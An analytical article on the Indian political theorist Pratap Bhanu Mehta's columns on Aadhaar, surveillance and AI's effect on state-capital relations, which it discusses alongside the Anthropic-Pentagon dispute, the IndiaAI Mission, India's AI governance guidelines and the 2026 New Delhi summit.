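# Pratap Bhanu Mehta in India's Debate on AI and Democracy

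## Who Pratap Bhanu Mehta is and how his columns have been received

Pratap Bhanu Mehta (born 1967) is an Indian political theorist. He is a contributing editor of *The Indian Express*, an English-language daily, and writes opinion columns for it. He writes mostly about the constitution, the courts and the conduct of governments, and since at least 2012 he has also written about the powers that digital systems give the Indian state. On 21 February 2026, he argued in *As we contemplate possibilities of AI, it is wreaking enduring transformations* that AI is binding large companies to the state.

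Others in India had been arguing about technology and the state for years. The Indian government, which Narendra Modi and his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) have led since 2014, funds AI development through its IndiaAI Mission. Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys, headed the project behind Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, according to the Jackson School of International Studies' *The Aadhaar Card*. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights organisation that the lawyer Apar Gupta helped to found, campaigns and litigates over privacy, surveillance and free expression.

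Three terms recur in all their writing. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier this year may not next year. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. As Mehta noted, frontier AI needs a great deal of compute, along with energy and scarce specialists. Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data that others can build services on. Examples include Aadhaar, which a welfare department can use to check a claimant's identity instead of building its own identity system, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which people use to send money between bank accounts by phone.

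### Career

Mehta studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and took a doctorate in politics at Princeton, with a thesis on Adam Smith. He taught at Harvard, at New York University's law school and at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi. He then ran the Centre for Policy Research, a New Delhi think tank, until 2017, when he became vice-chancellor of Ashoka University, a private liberal-arts university outside Delhi. He gave up that post in July 2019 but stayed on as a professor until March 2021. Newslaundry's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta resigns as professor at Ashoka University* (2021) quotes him as saying he stepped down as vice-chancellor to "return to a more full-time academic life".

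Much of his scholarship concerns how public bodies work and why they fail. He and the political scientist Devesh Kapur edited *Public Institutions in India* (2005), and in 2017 they edited another book on the subject with Milan Vaishnav. In 2006 Mehta left the National Knowledge Commission, an advisory body to the prime minister, in protest at the Congress-led coalition government's higher-education policies. In 2016, with the BJP in power, he left the executive committee of the Nehru Memorial Museum and Library because the government had picked a politically connected bureaucrat as its director. He is a critic of Modi, as the press usually describes him, but he also quarrelled with earlier governments.

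### Power, liberty and institutions

In his short book *The Burden of Democracy* (2003), Mehta blamed the disappointments of Indian democracy largely on social inequality and a mistaken idea of what the state is for. He argued that inequality denies people self-respect as well as money. They then look to politics for that self-respect, so controlling the state can matter more to them than making it answer to everyone. In his columns on digital power, he applies a similar worry to particular laws and machines, repeatedly asking who can use a given power and whom they have to answer to.

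Mehta was at first hopeful about Aadhaar. In "Laying a new aadhaar", a column of 25 October 2012 that Krishnaswamy (2013) reposted on a blog opposed to the scheme, he defended the plan to pay subsidies in cash through Aadhaar. He argued that cash lets poor people decide for themselves what they need, and he called it paternalism to doubt that they could choose sensibly. He wrote that cash would also remove many middlemen and could end the worst price distortions in fertiliser and fuel. He gave privacy one sentence, saying that the concerns were legitimate and still had to be dealt with.

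Mehta's main warning in 2012 was about the bureaucracy. He thought Aadhaar would need a more sophisticated state than India had, while parts of the political establishment seemed to think it would let them avoid building a competent one. Without such a state, he argued, the old dysfunction would continue under a layer of technology. Citizens had also spent years hearing that the state fails at most things, so trusting it with such a powerful tool was a leap of faith for most of them.

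By 2014 he was writing about surveillance in a darker tone. In *Maximum mistrust*, Mehta (2014) wrote that surveillance in India seemed to serve discipline more than it reduced risk. After parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016, Mehta (2016), in *Privacy after Aadhaar*, attacked both its contents and the way the government had passed it.

India's constitution reserves the label "money bill" for bills about taxation and public spending. The Rajya Sabha, the upper house, can suggest changes to a money bill but cannot block it, and the speaker of the lower house decides which bills qualify. The government did not control the Rajya Sabha, and the speaker accepted the Aadhaar bill as a money bill. Mehta's procedural complaint was that if a law with such consequences for rights and state power was a money bill, practically any law could be one. Three days after his column, Gupta (2016)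 pointed out in *The Basis Of Privacy* that the Rajya Sabha had proposed five amendments, all touching on privacy, and that the lower house had rejected every one.

Mehta had two substantive objections to the act. First, it let officials set privacy aside for national security, a broader ground than the public emergency or public safety that had traditionally justified phone taps, and no independent body would review their decisions. A small group of bureaucrats could therefore make a person's privacy irrelevant. Second, many agencies would attach their records to the same number. Each database may be harmless alone, but anyone who can link them can piece together a person's life. He quoted a proposal by the economist Partha Mukhopadhyay that linking databases should require consent from several key-holders, with oversight by the legislature and redress in court. Mehta thought the problem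 could be solved in principle, but only within a comprehensive privacy law, which India did not have. Gupta went further and saw the lack of such a law, more than the Aadhaar bill itself, as the core deficiency.

Defenders of the scheme argued that people already give their data to Google and Facebook, so they could give it to the state too. Mehta said that this might be a reason to regulate the companies more strictly. More importantly, the state can coerce people, imprison them and take away their rights in ways a company cannot. He did not think private power was trivial, only that it "operates differently", so he wanted a stricter standard of accountability for the state. This common liberal distinction worked well for his argument in 2016, but it depends on companies and the state being reasonably separate, which he came to doubt in the column on AI.

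Mehta also argued that by binding itself with safeguards, which officials tend to regard as obstacles, a state earns the trust it needs to act forcefully when it has to. His 2016 position is less of a reversal from 2012 than it looks. In both columns his support for Aadhaar depends on whether the state deserves trust, and by 2016 he had seen the government fail that test in the way it passed the law.

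The Pegasus affair of July 2021 was a harder case for him. Pegasus is spyware that takes over a phone without its owner clicking on anything and lets its operator read messages, switch on the camera and track the owner's movements. Press reports named Indian journalists, politicians and officials as possible targets. According to The India Forum's *The Pegasus Case Must be Used to Press for Change*, the government neither admitted nor denied using it and said only that no "unauthorised interception" had taken place.

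In *What the Pegasus scandal means for Indian democracy*, Mehta (2021) described privacy as having a space of one's own in which one's thoughts are not an instrument of someone else's purposes, rather than as a wish to hide, as people often treat it. He therefore called surveillance a moral affront. His position is close to what political theorists call freedom as non-domination, the view that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. On this view, tapping a phone wrongs its owner even before anyone uses the recording. Gupta, in an interview with the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2021), said that the Supreme Court had connected surveillance with self-censorship, meaning that people who fear their phones will be infected stop criticising the government. Gupta's claim concerns effects that could in principle be measured, and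 Mehta's objection would hold even if they were found to be small.

He then turned to the Supreme Court. The alleged targets included a woman who had accused a former chief justice of sexual harassment, and her family. Mehta already thought the court had handled her complaint disgracefully. If people also suspected that spyware was involved, they would no longer see the court as merely prone to error and would wonder whether surveillance had affected its proceedings. He didn't claim to know that anyone had influenced the judges. He called this a serious charge that nobody should make lightly, and so he wanted the suspicion removed. A court depends on its credibility, which an unanswered suspicion can damage even if it is false.

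### Readers, and the resignation from Ashoka

These columns are read well beyond political theory. The IAS Hub's *The shadow of Pegasus* (2021), revision notes for India's civil-service examinations, condenses an *Indian Express* piece on the Pegasus affair. The notes do not name Mehta, but some of the wording is his, so some future officials probably studied his criticism of the state. Abroad, Index on Censorship's *India’s elections*, on the 2014 campaign, ended its discussion of why religious division still shaped Indian politics with his view. EducationWorld's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta resigns as Ashoka University professor* (2021) ranked him among the country's foremost scholars of politics and constitutional law.

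That praise came when he left Ashoka. In a letter dated 15 March 2021, which Scroll.in's *It's been made clear I may be considered a political liability* printed in full, Mehta wrote that a meeting with the university's founders had made it "abundantly clear" that his association with Ashoka might be considered a political liability. He said the founders saw his public writing in support of freedom and equal respect for all citizens as a risk to the university, and that he was leaving in its interest. He offered to finish teaching his class informally and asked the administration to look after his driver, who had moved jobs with him. He added that a liberal university needs a liberal political and social setting to flourish, applying the argument of his columns to his own employer.

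In the letter, Mehta described founders who expected trouble, but he did not say that any minister or official had asked for his removal. Such an expectation can have the same effect as an order without anyone giving one, and it leaves very little that an outsider could prove.

The university's account shifted over the following weeks. Its spokesperson confirmed Mehta's resignation and praised his contribution, EducationWorld reported, while Newslaundry said the university "sidestepped" the question of whether his criticism of the government had contributed to it. The vice-chancellor, Malabika Sarkar, told students at an online meeting that she had asked him to withdraw the resignation and that nobody had consulted her beforehand, according to The Quint. Within days the university issued a joint statement with Mehta in which it acknowledged lapses in its institutional processes. In April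 it told Times Higher Education that it "strongly refutes" what it regarded as speculation (*Indian scholars fear further squeeze on freedom as sector expands*).

This seems to have reassured few of his colleagues. The economist Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the Modi government, resigned from Ashoka the same week and complained of a lack of space for academic expression and freedom, according to The Week's *Clear that my association is a political liability* (2021). Faculty members wrote to the vice-chancellor and warned, in a statement quoted by Scroll.in, of a "chilling precedent" if Mehta had lost his position over his views. Students boycotted classes and demanded that the university take him back. Academics abroad signed an open letter supporting him. Mehta did not return to the post.

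### A criticism from Aadhaar's opponents

Some of Mehta's critics think he concedes too much to the state. On 26 September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Aadhaar Verdict* presented the ruling as a middle path, and Nilekani (2018), in *The Aadhaar verdict will help us leapfrog to a more equitable society*, welcomed it as support for the project's inclusive vision. In a column of 28 September called "Verdict as First Word", Mehta sided with the majority because he thought its judgment would check "the mindless application of Aadhaar". A writer in The Beacon, an Indian online magazine, called this his "liberal vote" and objected to the bargain it endorsed. The state had justified Aadhaar by saying that welfare money leaks away without a proper identification system. The critic thought this claim was unsound and that the poor were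 being made to trade their privacy for benefits they were already entitled to.

Mehta and the critic are closer on the facts than the tone suggests, since the critic notes that Mehta accused the judges of being cavalier in accepting the state's empirical claims. The objection about who bears the burden is harder to answer. Unlike a salaried professional, who can do without subsidised grain, a family that depends on it can't really refuse to give its fingerprints. In 2012 Mehta had praised cash transfers for widening the choices of the poor. They do let a family choose what to buy, but if the money comes only with an Aadhaar number, the family loses the choice of staying out of the database. The safeguards he asked for in 2016, with several key-holders and a right to go to court, would limit what officials can do with the data afterwards, but they would not let that family refuse to hand it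 over.

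## Mehta's argument that AI binds companies to the state

Mehta's column of 21 February 2026 is about state-capital relations, meaning how governments and large companies depend on and can pressure each other. Rai (2020) used the term before the AI boom, in *The Emergence of a Different Order?*, for a state's direct dealings with particular firms as well as its indirect ones. Much of the writing on AI and the economy is about jobs. Mehta thought AI was already changing how governments and companies deal with each other, and that this might explain a good deal of recent politics.

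### Two explanations of the backlash against globalisation

Mehta began by asking why so many countries have turned against globalisation. The usual explanation is that factories closed, wages stagnated, inequality rose and some people feared for their culture, while governments failed to share out the overall gains. If that explanation is complete, a stronger welfare state could fix the problem, and governments and companies could otherwise carry on as before.

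The other answer is that big companies lost interest in the old system. Manufacturers wanted open borders because they could spread production across many countries. AI companies need other things, many of them from governments. On this account, the backlash is "a technology-driven realignment from above" more than a revolt by voters. Mehta called this theory "more conspiratorial" than the first and probably a rival to it. He spent the rest of the column on it.

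This theory fits poorly with the events of 2016. Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump that year, when AI needed far less compute and few governments were competing over it. Mehta wrote of technological change "culminating in" AI, so his theory might also cover earlier platforms and cloud computing, but he didn't trace that history. His theory better explains what governments have done since about 2022, when the United States began to subsidise chip plants on a large scale and restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Lost factory jobs could explain the votes and AI the later policies, so Mehta was too quick to treat the two theories as competitors.

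### Territory and the threat to leave

The first of Mehta's three mechanisms is physical. A company that develops frontier AI can't easily move its data centres and power supply, so once it has built in a country, it has to follow that country's laws. ORF Middle East (2026) reports that the largest class of data centre draws more than 10 megawatts continuously, and that some draw over 200, as much as a medium-sized city. Each costs between hundreds of millions and more than a billion dollars to build and operate.

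Mehta compared Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google to the infrastructure monopolies of the early twentieth century, which owned heavy assets and controlled each stage of their business. The comparison is partly right, but none of the four runs the plants that make its most advanced chips, and Apple earns most of its money from devices that other companies assemble in several countries.

What companies lose, in his view, is exit, meaning the power to move their business to another country, which they can use as a threat against governments and workers. Take a garment firm and the owner of a data centre, and suppose a new tax would cost each of them $10 million a year. The garment firm rents its factory. Shipping its sewing machines abroad and training new workers would cost it $15 million once, so the move would pay for itself in eighteen months. The finance minister can do the same sum and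 may drop the tax. The data-centre owner has spent $1 billion and could recover perhaps $400 million by removing the servers and selling the building. It would lose $600 million to escape the tax, as much as sixty years of payments. So it stays and pays. (The sums are invented, but the gap between the two firms would survive a good deal of adjustment.)

Now suppose the government demands personal records instead of money. The garment firm's payroll and order books are of little use for watching the public. The data-centre owner may hold the messages and payment records of millions of people, and it can't leave cheaply, for the same reason as before. It could still go to court, or encrypt the data so that it has nothing readable to hand over, but it can't threaten to leave as the garment firm can.

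The example also shows where Mehta overstated his case. Before building, a data-centre owner can choose among countries, and governments may offer it tax breaks and cheap electricity. The advantage passes to the government only after the data centre is built. Political economists noticed the same pattern with mines and oil wells and called it the "obsolescing bargain". AI companies also keep building, so a government that makes heavy demands on the first data centre may never get a second. A state can grow stronger while companies can still credibly threaten to leave. In *Two Indias*, Sinha described renewed state power in India alongside business influence and the threat of exit.

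Mehta cited the economic historian Karl Polanyi when describing the older world, in which companies that could move between countries constrained governments. He took Polanyi as suggesting that states were increasingly "embedded in markets". This is a loose reading, because *The Great Transformation* (1944) is mainly about society. Polanyi argued that economic life had been part of social relations until nineteenth-century liberals tried to make society fit a market that ran by its own rules. He also insisted that governments had built that market deliberately. In his best line, Mehta uses the same vocabulary to say that capital is now re-embedding itself in the state, when many people had hoped to see markets re-embedded in society. Polanyi would have been less surprised by this than they were, because he thought societies would try to protect themselves from the market and saw fascism as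 one form this could take.

### Prices, permission and surveillance

Mehta's second mechanism concerns how markets work. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that prices sum up knowledge that is scattered among millions of people and that no planner could gather. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they never learn why. Mehta wrote that with AI, "information becomes price". A company that knows what a customer has bought, searched for and put up with can predict what that customer will pay and charge accordingly.

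Mehta used Hayek fairly here, and the contrast he drew can be extended. Hayek's prices are public, so everyone who buys tin can learn of a shortage that someone else has noticed. Customers learn very little from a personal price, and the knowledge behind it stays with the seller. But Mehta named no market in which computed allocation has replaced the ordinary kind. Sellers still have rivals, and a customer who dislikes one app's fare can open another. Hayek also thought that much useful knowledge was too local and fleeting for anyone to centralise, and Mehta assumed, without arguing for it, that AI has overcome this.

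Companies need the state because these systems require access to data and legal permission to use it. Mehta saw a possible exchange in which companies get the data and the government learns more about its citizens. The same infrastructure would then be used to serve customers and to monitor them. In 2016, writing about Aadhaar, he had treated the state's power to coerce as different in kind from anything a company could do. By 2026, he was describing companies that use their own reach to extend the state's.

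Mehta does not explain how needing the state's permission leads a company to help with surveillance. Banks and drug makers need permission too, and a regulator could license an AI company on condition that it keep its data from the police. The exchange he describes happens only where a government wants to watch people and no court or regulator stops it. He has argued for years that India's institutions fail to restrain the government in this way, so he could have supplied the missing step from his own work.

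### The contest between states

The third mechanism is rivalry between countries. Mehta argued that countries used to compete for access to markets and now compete to control chips, rare minerals, cloud infrastructure and the general-purpose models that others build on. This is techno-nationalism, a policy that treats control of advanced technology as a source of national power. China is his clearest case because its ruling party has long directed strategic industries. He thought the United States was heading the same way through export controls, chip subsidies and security reviews, while describing these measures in terms of innovation and resilience.

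This part of the argument has the best support. Vivek Katju, a former Indian diplomat, made a similar point the same day in a Hindi column that AFEIAS's *Important Newsclippings* (2026) reprinted. He noted that China controls exports of critical minerals and rare earths and that the United States dominates exports of semiconductors. Modi had just asked the AI Impact Summit, the international meeting India hosted in New Delhi that week, not to treat AI as a strategic asset, but Katju observed that both leading AI powers do.

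In an earlier *Indian Express* column, Mohan (2019) described digital policy as steering between the competing interests of the state and the citizen, companies and consumers, and domestic and foreign capital. Mehta claims that the state and the largest companies have begun to merge, which would leave the government poorly placed to arbitrate between those companies and everyone else.

Mehta's mechanisms favour different sides, though. Immovable data centres give a government power over a company, while rivalry with China gives the company power over the government, which can't risk crippling its best AI developer. Mehta called both "alignment" and didn't say who prevails when the government and the company want different things.

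### His evidence, and the problem for India

Mehta offered two pieces of evidence and called both indirect. He wrote that nationalism in populist movements redistributes little and mostly gives cover to coordination between political and business elites. He also wrote that the technology industry has lost its old libertarian dreams of currencies beyond state control and networks without hierarchy. Both observations are plausible, but neither is specific to AI. Nationalist politicians were close to big business long before large AI models existed, and technology companies might have dropped their libertarianism simply because they grew rich and gained governments as customers.

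He conceded that his interpretation "certainly overstates the coherence of the transformation". Older institutions and markets will survive, labour still matters and countries still depend on one another. He also wrote that time would show which theory of the backlash lasts. In his last sentence, he asked readers not to forget the transformation that AI "has already brought about". It is hard to tell how firmly he holds the view, but he is probably more confident about the direction of change than about the full theory.

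Mehta discussed India in one paragraph, alongside much of Europe. He thought that how heavily such places regulate now mattered less than whether their domestic companies and the state could combine on a large enough scale to compete. But he had just described this sort of combination as comfortable with authoritarianism. If he is right, India must either fall behind or build the kind of combination he fears, and he didn't say which he would prefer. He warned that techno-nationalism would not restore public trust in institutions, might worsen inequalities of power, and could provoke a deeper backlash if capital became more concentrated.

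India also complicates his point about territory. The Wire's *The Chimera Called AI Hub* noted that the country imports almost all its high-end chips and relies on foreign cloud services for data storage. India can tax and regulate a foreign company that builds a data centre on its territory, but that doesn't give it sovereign AI, meaning AI it can build or run without another country's permission. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed to water, energy and grid capacity as more basic limits on India's ambitions for compute.

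### What Mehta left out

Mehta proposed no policy. He didn't mention the summit, although it had been major news all week, or the IndiaAI Mission, which comes closest to the combination of state and domestic capital he was describing. He treated liberty almost entirely as a matter of surveillance and social control, and didn't explain what happens when an automated system wrongly refuses someone a pension or how a citizen might challenge the decision.

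Others with similar worries went further, offering principles by which a law could be judged, though not detailed programmes. Vipra (2024), in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?*, had already objected to a policy that serves large domestic companies and state surveillance. She argued that a government's freedom to impose its wishes on its own people does not measure digital sovereignty, and that the aim should be suitable solutions to real problems. Three days after Mehta's column, BehanBox's *We Need to Remove the Halo Around AI* (2026) called for an approach based on the rule of law and constitutional values.

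Mehta came closest to a remedy two weeks later in a column on Adam Smith, though he didn't connect it to AI. In *Revisiting ‘The Wealth of Nations’ and its abiding suspicion of concentrated power*, Mehta (2026) praised Smith for seeing how private interests capture states, and presented free trade as a hard-headed way to discipline economic power. If the AI column is right, this remedy is failing where he would most want it, because governments that treat chips and models as strategic assets will not readily expose their own leading companies to foreign competition.

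### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Within a week, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the argument. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons without human control over targeting and firing. The Pentagon held that it could put a system it had lawfully bought to any lawful use. According to Negi's *The Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute*, a deadline passed on 27 February without agreement. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a classification the government more often applies to foreign firms such as China's Huawei. Military contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

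Mehta had written that big capital is "happy with helping states gain social control". Anthropic refused two things, one of them surveillance, and lost government business as a result. His claim is therefore too broad as a statement about what companies want.

The argument holds up better as a statement about what states can do to companies. T.K. Arun, in BasisPoint Insight, took the clash as proof that AI firms ultimately serve national interests. But the government's pressure came from its position as a customer and its hold over other companies that wanted its business, not from immovable data centres. Anthropic had been the only AI provider cleared for classified military networks, and the Pentagon began looking for replacements among Anthropic's competitors. One company's refusal may therefore change little if a rival will accept the terms. The state also depended on Anthropic, since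 the Pentagon, as Negi noted, kept using Claude during the conflict with Iran.

Mehta's theory risks becoming impossible to refute here, because a company that cooperates confirms it and so does one that resists and suffers for it. The courts offer a fairer test, since they could have protected a company that refused. Their rulings were split. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures for agencies outside the defence department, but soon afterwards an appeals court in Washington left the Pentagon's designation in force. In August, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California federal court found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's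 ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

The American state was therefore divided, and one part of it defended the company against another part. Mehta has written a great deal about judges but left them out of his account of AI. The outcome so far supports his argument, though less strongly than his theory would suggest.

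Negi drew a lesson for India that Mehta's account lacks. A foreign supplier can restrict how India uses a model, and a foreign government can cut off access. But a government that bullies domestic companies can wreck the industry it is trying to build. Negi therefore wanted India to settle its rules on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance beforehand, in its own law and military doctrine.

### Models that anyone can download

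Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, so anyone can copy the model and run it on their own machines in any country. This is a problem for an argument based on where data centres are located. In the column that AFEIAS reprinted, Katju argued that open-source development would keep AI out of any one country's control. The Sunday Guardian published a stronger version of this argument, which held that efficient designs such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek have cut costs so far that "the barrier is no longer capital but coordination".

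That goes too far. Running a finished model is much cheaper than training a new one at the frontier, and a service for hundreds of millions of users needs data centres whoever made the model. Mehta's point about territory holds for the companies that train frontier models, but it is much weaker for everyone who uses a model after its release. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks (Lawfare, 2026), but no government could do the same to copies already on other people's machines.

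Downloadable models can both protect and threaten liberty. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a foreign company. A police force can also run one to search through intercepted messages, and no supplier can refuse, as Anthropic did. Downloadable models weaken Mehta's theory of capital more than his fear of surveillance, because they may loosen the tie between companies and the state while leaving the state just as able to watch its citizens, or perhaps more able.

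### Other columns that week, and the response

*The Indian Express* also ran columns on AI by two politicians that weekend. Ram Madhav, a former general secretary of the BJP, published *As machines learn to think* (2026) on the same day as Mehta's column. He worried about lost jobs, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and machines that escape human control. He wanted a moral framework for AI, praised the Vatican for its early work on one, and approved of the summit's motto, "For the welfare of all – For the happiness of all". He also called AI "very democratic in nature" because any skilled group can build with it. That is true of many applications but hardly of the frontier models Mehta writes about. Mehta's whole column is about who controls AI. Madhav touched on this when he quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, but he then moved on to other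 dangers.

P. Chidambaram, a Congress politician and former finance minister, wrote about jobs the next day in *Aye for AI, but some fear too* (2026). He noted that India already had youth unemployment of 15 per cent and that AI threatened clerks, translators and bank tellers as well as the software industry. He was the most practical of the three, asking for heavy investment in education and health, support for small firms, and a rule that companies which destroy jobs by adopting AI must create an equal number. Neither he nor Mehta discussed how Mehta's argument bears on that rule. A company that can't leave the country is easier to hold to it, but a government that depends on the company for its technological standing may not want to enforce it.

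Mehta's column seems to have drawn very few published replies. Chidambaram didn't mention it, though the website that reproduces his piece displays a link to Mehta's beside it. Mehta's columns on war that spring drew more response. BasisPoint Insight's *When Neutrality Becomes Silence* (2026) discusses one of them by name, and The Leaflet's *Is ‘Realism’ to blame for the escalating global conflict?* responds at length to his criticism of foreign-policy realism.

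Mehta has written little else on AI. QOSHE's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta*, an aggregator's list of his columns from June 2025 to April 2026, includes one other piece with AI in its headline, "Take a bow, AI — you’re getting closer to humanity", from October 2025. That piece is probably not his, since the list also includes the newspaper's unsigned editorials and a column by Yogendra Yadav.

The column reached candidates for the civil service. La Excellence IAS Academy's *AI’s Impact on State–Capital Relations*, a study note from a coaching college in Hyderabad, summarises it point by point without naming Mehta. Most of the summary is accurate, but Mehta had asked whether states and domestic companies in India and Europe could combine on a sufficient scale, while the note states that India and Europe "must scale state capacity and domestic capital".

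## The government and Nandan Nilekani on spreading AI through India

Mehta asked whether Indian companies and the state could combine on a large enough scale to compete in AI. The closest official attempt is the IndiaAI Mission, which funds compute, models, data, skills and AI applications. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion) for five years, according to *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, PIB.

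### How the IndiaAI Mission works

Private companies supply the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use for most AI training. The companies bid an hourly price, and the government subsidises the hours that approved users book. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the suppliers include the Reliance group's Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, Yotta and smaller firms such as E2E Networks.

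Students, startups, researchers, universities and government departments can apply for GPU time, according to Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*. By February 2026 the Mission had more than 38,000 GPUs available at ₹65 an hour (about 70 US cents), which PIB puts at nearly a third of the average world price. The ₹65 seems to be an average, since Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* gave a rate of ₹92 an hour for Nvidia's widely used H100.

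The lowest bids averaged about ₹115 per GPU hour after three rounds, so the government covers roughly ₹50 of that. A startup that trains a model on 1,000 chips for thirty days uses 720,000 GPU hours. At these average prices, it pays about ₹47 million and the government adds ₹36 million.

Government bodies have been the largest group of users. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that in March they had 78 of the 190 approved projects, against 46 for startups and small firms. By August the number of projects had grown to 237, with 9.3 million GPU hours between them, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), which summarises a minister's reply to parliament. Running day and night, 38,000 chips would use up those hours in about ten days. Unless the reply leaves out time granted separately to the model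 builders, most of the capacity has had no subsidised user.

In October a senior official likewise told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. Under new terms for the next 10,000 chips, it will buy five years of GPU time in advance from the winning bidders and distribute it as people apply, so taxpayers will bear the loss if demand stays weak.

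The Mission also pays for models. More than 500 applicants sent proposals, and by August 2026 the government had chosen 20. Twelve were for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and eight were for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. According to ANI, the first results include models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from the startup Sarvam AI, a speech model from Gnani.AI and multilingual models from BharatGen, a group that IIT Bombay leads.

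Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objected that compute subsidies take more than 40 per cent of the budget, as estimated by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank. Compute gets cheaper every year without India's help, and a chip bought now will be nearly worthless in about eight years. Sahdev would rather spend the money on data in India's many languages, which no foreign company is rushing to collect. This seems right for additional spending, given how many chips have no user. The argument is weaker against the whole subsidy, because a team that wants to train a model this year can't wait until 2030 for cheaper chips.

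The Mission's chips are imported too. *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a short notice from the government's e-governance division (NeGD), acknowledges that GPUs "are primarily manufactured in one country", without naming Taiwan.

### What the governance guidelines ask

In November 2025, a committee appointed by the electronics and IT ministry and led by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The guidelines rest on seven principles, which the committee calls sutras. One, "Innovation over Restraint", holds that responsible innovation should come before caution, all else being equal. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law yet because it thought existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime could deal with many of the risks if regulators enforced them promptly.

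Companies should obey those laws and be able to prove it when a regulator asks. They should also publish reports on the harm their systems might do in India, though they may send sensitive parts to regulators in confidence. People should have a way to complain to companies and get an answer in reasonable time. Most of what goes beyond existing law is voluntary, but the committee wanted complaint procedures to become compulsory and expected some other measures to follow as the industry matures. A company's liability would depend on its role in the chain from developer to user, how risky the system is and how careful the company has been.

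The committee said the state should avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless it finds them necessary, and should act first where harm is "real and present". The state should also build a national database of AI incidents, to which companies can report without fear of penalties. The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, with technical help from the existing AI Safety Institute. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the official summary, admits that voluntary frameworks can't be enforced and that users often have no effective way to complain.

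The government's chief scientific adviser would chair the suggested Governance Group, and the other members would come from ministries, regulators and official advisory bodies. Anyone who shares Mehta's worries will notice that it has no members from outside official bodies. The committee's six kinds of AI risk include market concentration (as a threat to supply) and attacks on national security, but not surveillance by the state. One of the jobs it gave the Safety Institute is to foster partnerships with companies on tools for law enforcement.

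The committee most favours what it calls a techno-legal approach, in which engineers build a legal rule into the system so that the rule is hard to break. Its example is a scheme that shares personal data only when a digital consent token accompanies the request. Such a token can stop a bank from taking records without asking, but it does much less for someone who must consent to receive a benefit, which was the difficulty with Aadhaar. The committee itself wrote that the scheme has a limited role once a model is trained.

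### The AI Impact Summit

The government used the New Delhi summit of 16 to 20 February 2026 to present this approach to the world. Earlier summits in this international series on AI had concentrated on safety, and none had been held in the Global South. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.) says the New Delhi summit gave priority to how AI could reach the people whom technology usually reaches last, and to who controls the resources needed to develop AI.

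The summit's main product was the New Delhi Declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations endorsed, including the United States and China. Telangana Today later put the number at 91. The declaration is not binding. The text on Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", which probably made it easier for both the United States and China to endorse it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

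Fortune's headline put the investment at $200 billion, while Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) reported more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure and $20 billion for startups working on advanced technology. These figures are promises, and companies often announce the same project more than once.

Published attendance figures also differ. Beforehand, the government expected 15 to 20 heads of government and more than 50 ministers. *Notes from Asia-Pacific region* (2026), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reported more than 20 and more than 60 respectively, with more than 100 countries represented. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reported about 118 countries.

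### Nilekani's case for uses over models

Nandan Nilekani agrees with the government that India should spread AI widely, but he has been less enthusiastic about building large models. In 2017 he returned to Infosys, one of the country's largest IT services companies, as non-executive chairman. Infosys earns its money by applying technology for other businesses, so his advice suits his company, though he may well believe it for other reasons.

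By 2024 Nilekani was saying that India would become the "AI use case capital of the world". A use case is a practical job for AI, such as a spoken assistant that tells a farmer in Marathi when to sow. BQ Prime's *Nandan Nilekani Says India To Be AI Use-Case Capital Of World* reports that he made the prediction, with agriculture, education and healthcare as the main fields, at a Bengaluru event his foundation helped to run. In October 2024, at a Meta event in the same city, he advised India to leave building large language models to the rich Silicon Valley companies and to use those models to build small ones of its own.

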